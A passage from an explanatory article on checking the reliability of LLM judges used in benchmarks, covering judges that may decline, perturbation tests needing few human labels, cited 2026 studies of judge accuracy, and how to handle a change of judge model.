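The accuracy of the three agents can be below 50% because ties count as wrong. The rule for declining mostly prevented wrong verdicts, since the agents would have been right on only about 4% of the pairs they declined. But the same model was far more accurate when asked directly, so being able to decline doesn't make a judge good. The accuracy of a judge that can decline is meaningful only alongside the share of cases it decides and the result of a simpler judge.

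Leaving out the declined cases would also distort a leaderboard, because they are probably harder than average. Suppose a judge decides 80% of a model's answers, correctly passes 75% of those, and declines the rest. People grade a random sample of the declined answers and pass 40% of them. The model's estimated pass rate is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 40% = 68%, whereas leaving out the declined answers would give 75%.

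### Checks that need few human labels

Some errors are detectable without grading a large sample, because the right reaction to a change is known in advance:

| Check | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Submit an empty answer | A score near 0 on both criteria |
| Plant one error in a good answer | Lower correctness |
| Replace a needed screenshot with a blank or unrelated one | Lower scores, or a note that the judge can't check the answer |
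| Replace the reference with a wrong one | The judge follows the reference or reports the conflict, depending on its instructions |
| Repeat some of the answer's sentences | No increase in the score |
| Change only blank lines outside the code | The same score |
| Run the same prompt again | Nearly the same score |

An empty answer is a useful test for InfiBench-V, because a judge that reads the rubric literally could give an empty answer or a refusal 50 points for correctness. The swap test is also useful for pairwise judges.

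Programs can make many of the changes automatically. *BabelJudge* (2026) cuts off the end of an answer, shuffles its sentences, alters numbers, removes names or repeats sentences. An altered port or version number would be a realistic planted error in a code answer.

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) present a free tool that uses a model to write such variants and lets people review them. They tested it on safety benchmarks and student essays, not on code. In one test, the tool inserted rule violations into 16 records of AI agents at work. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each judged 14 correctly, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged 11 correctly. On most of the benchmarks, the judges did worst when only the spacing or indentation changed. But indentation is part of Python's syntax, so a layout test for Python code must not change it.

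Planting errors still takes some human work. People had to edit 14 of the 16 altered records, mainly because the model that wrote them tended to avoid producing harmful content. A small test also leaves a judge's miss rate uncertain. Even if a judge catches all ten planted errors, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%.

Checking a judge can produce results bad enough to rule it out. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of rubrics, Mistral-7B wrote pairs of responses, with one response in each pair meeting a given criterion and the other violating it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the judge, gave the right verdict on both responses in only 37.7% of 493 pairs and got both wrong in 17.8%.

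The wrong-reference test needs two candidate answers, one that matches the false reference and one that contradicts it. Otherwise, a judge that rejects everything could seem to follow the reference. Larger judges should be tested too, because Lee, Hwang and colleagues found that false references affected Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-30B more than the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.

Passing all of these checks doesn't make a judge accurate, because planted bugs are probably easier to spot than models' own mistakes.

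### When the judge model changes

Companies update and retire their models, so a benchmark's judge may change even if the questions stay the same. Switching to a more accurate judge can still make new scores incomparable with old ones. Suppose the old judge gave a model 74 points and its scores were 6 points too high on average, while the new judge gives the same model 70 and its scores are 2 points too high on average. The corrected score is 68 both times, but the model looks worse if the uncorrected scores are compared.

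The human labels remain usable. Fiedler points out that running the new judge on the same labelled answers gives its error rates without new human work. The benchmark's builders should then regrade every model on the leaderboard with the new judge, because correcting a mixture of old and new scores adds uncertainty. They should also repeat the label-free checks, since a more accurate judge may react differently to a blank screenshot or a wrong reference.

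The same applies to a change in the prompt, the rubric or the settings, so it is worth recording the judge's exact version with every score and saving its full replies. Regrading the labelled answers every few months would show whether the judge has drifted, even if no change was announced.

New candidate models require new labels, however, because the old error rates may not hold if their mistakes are subtler.
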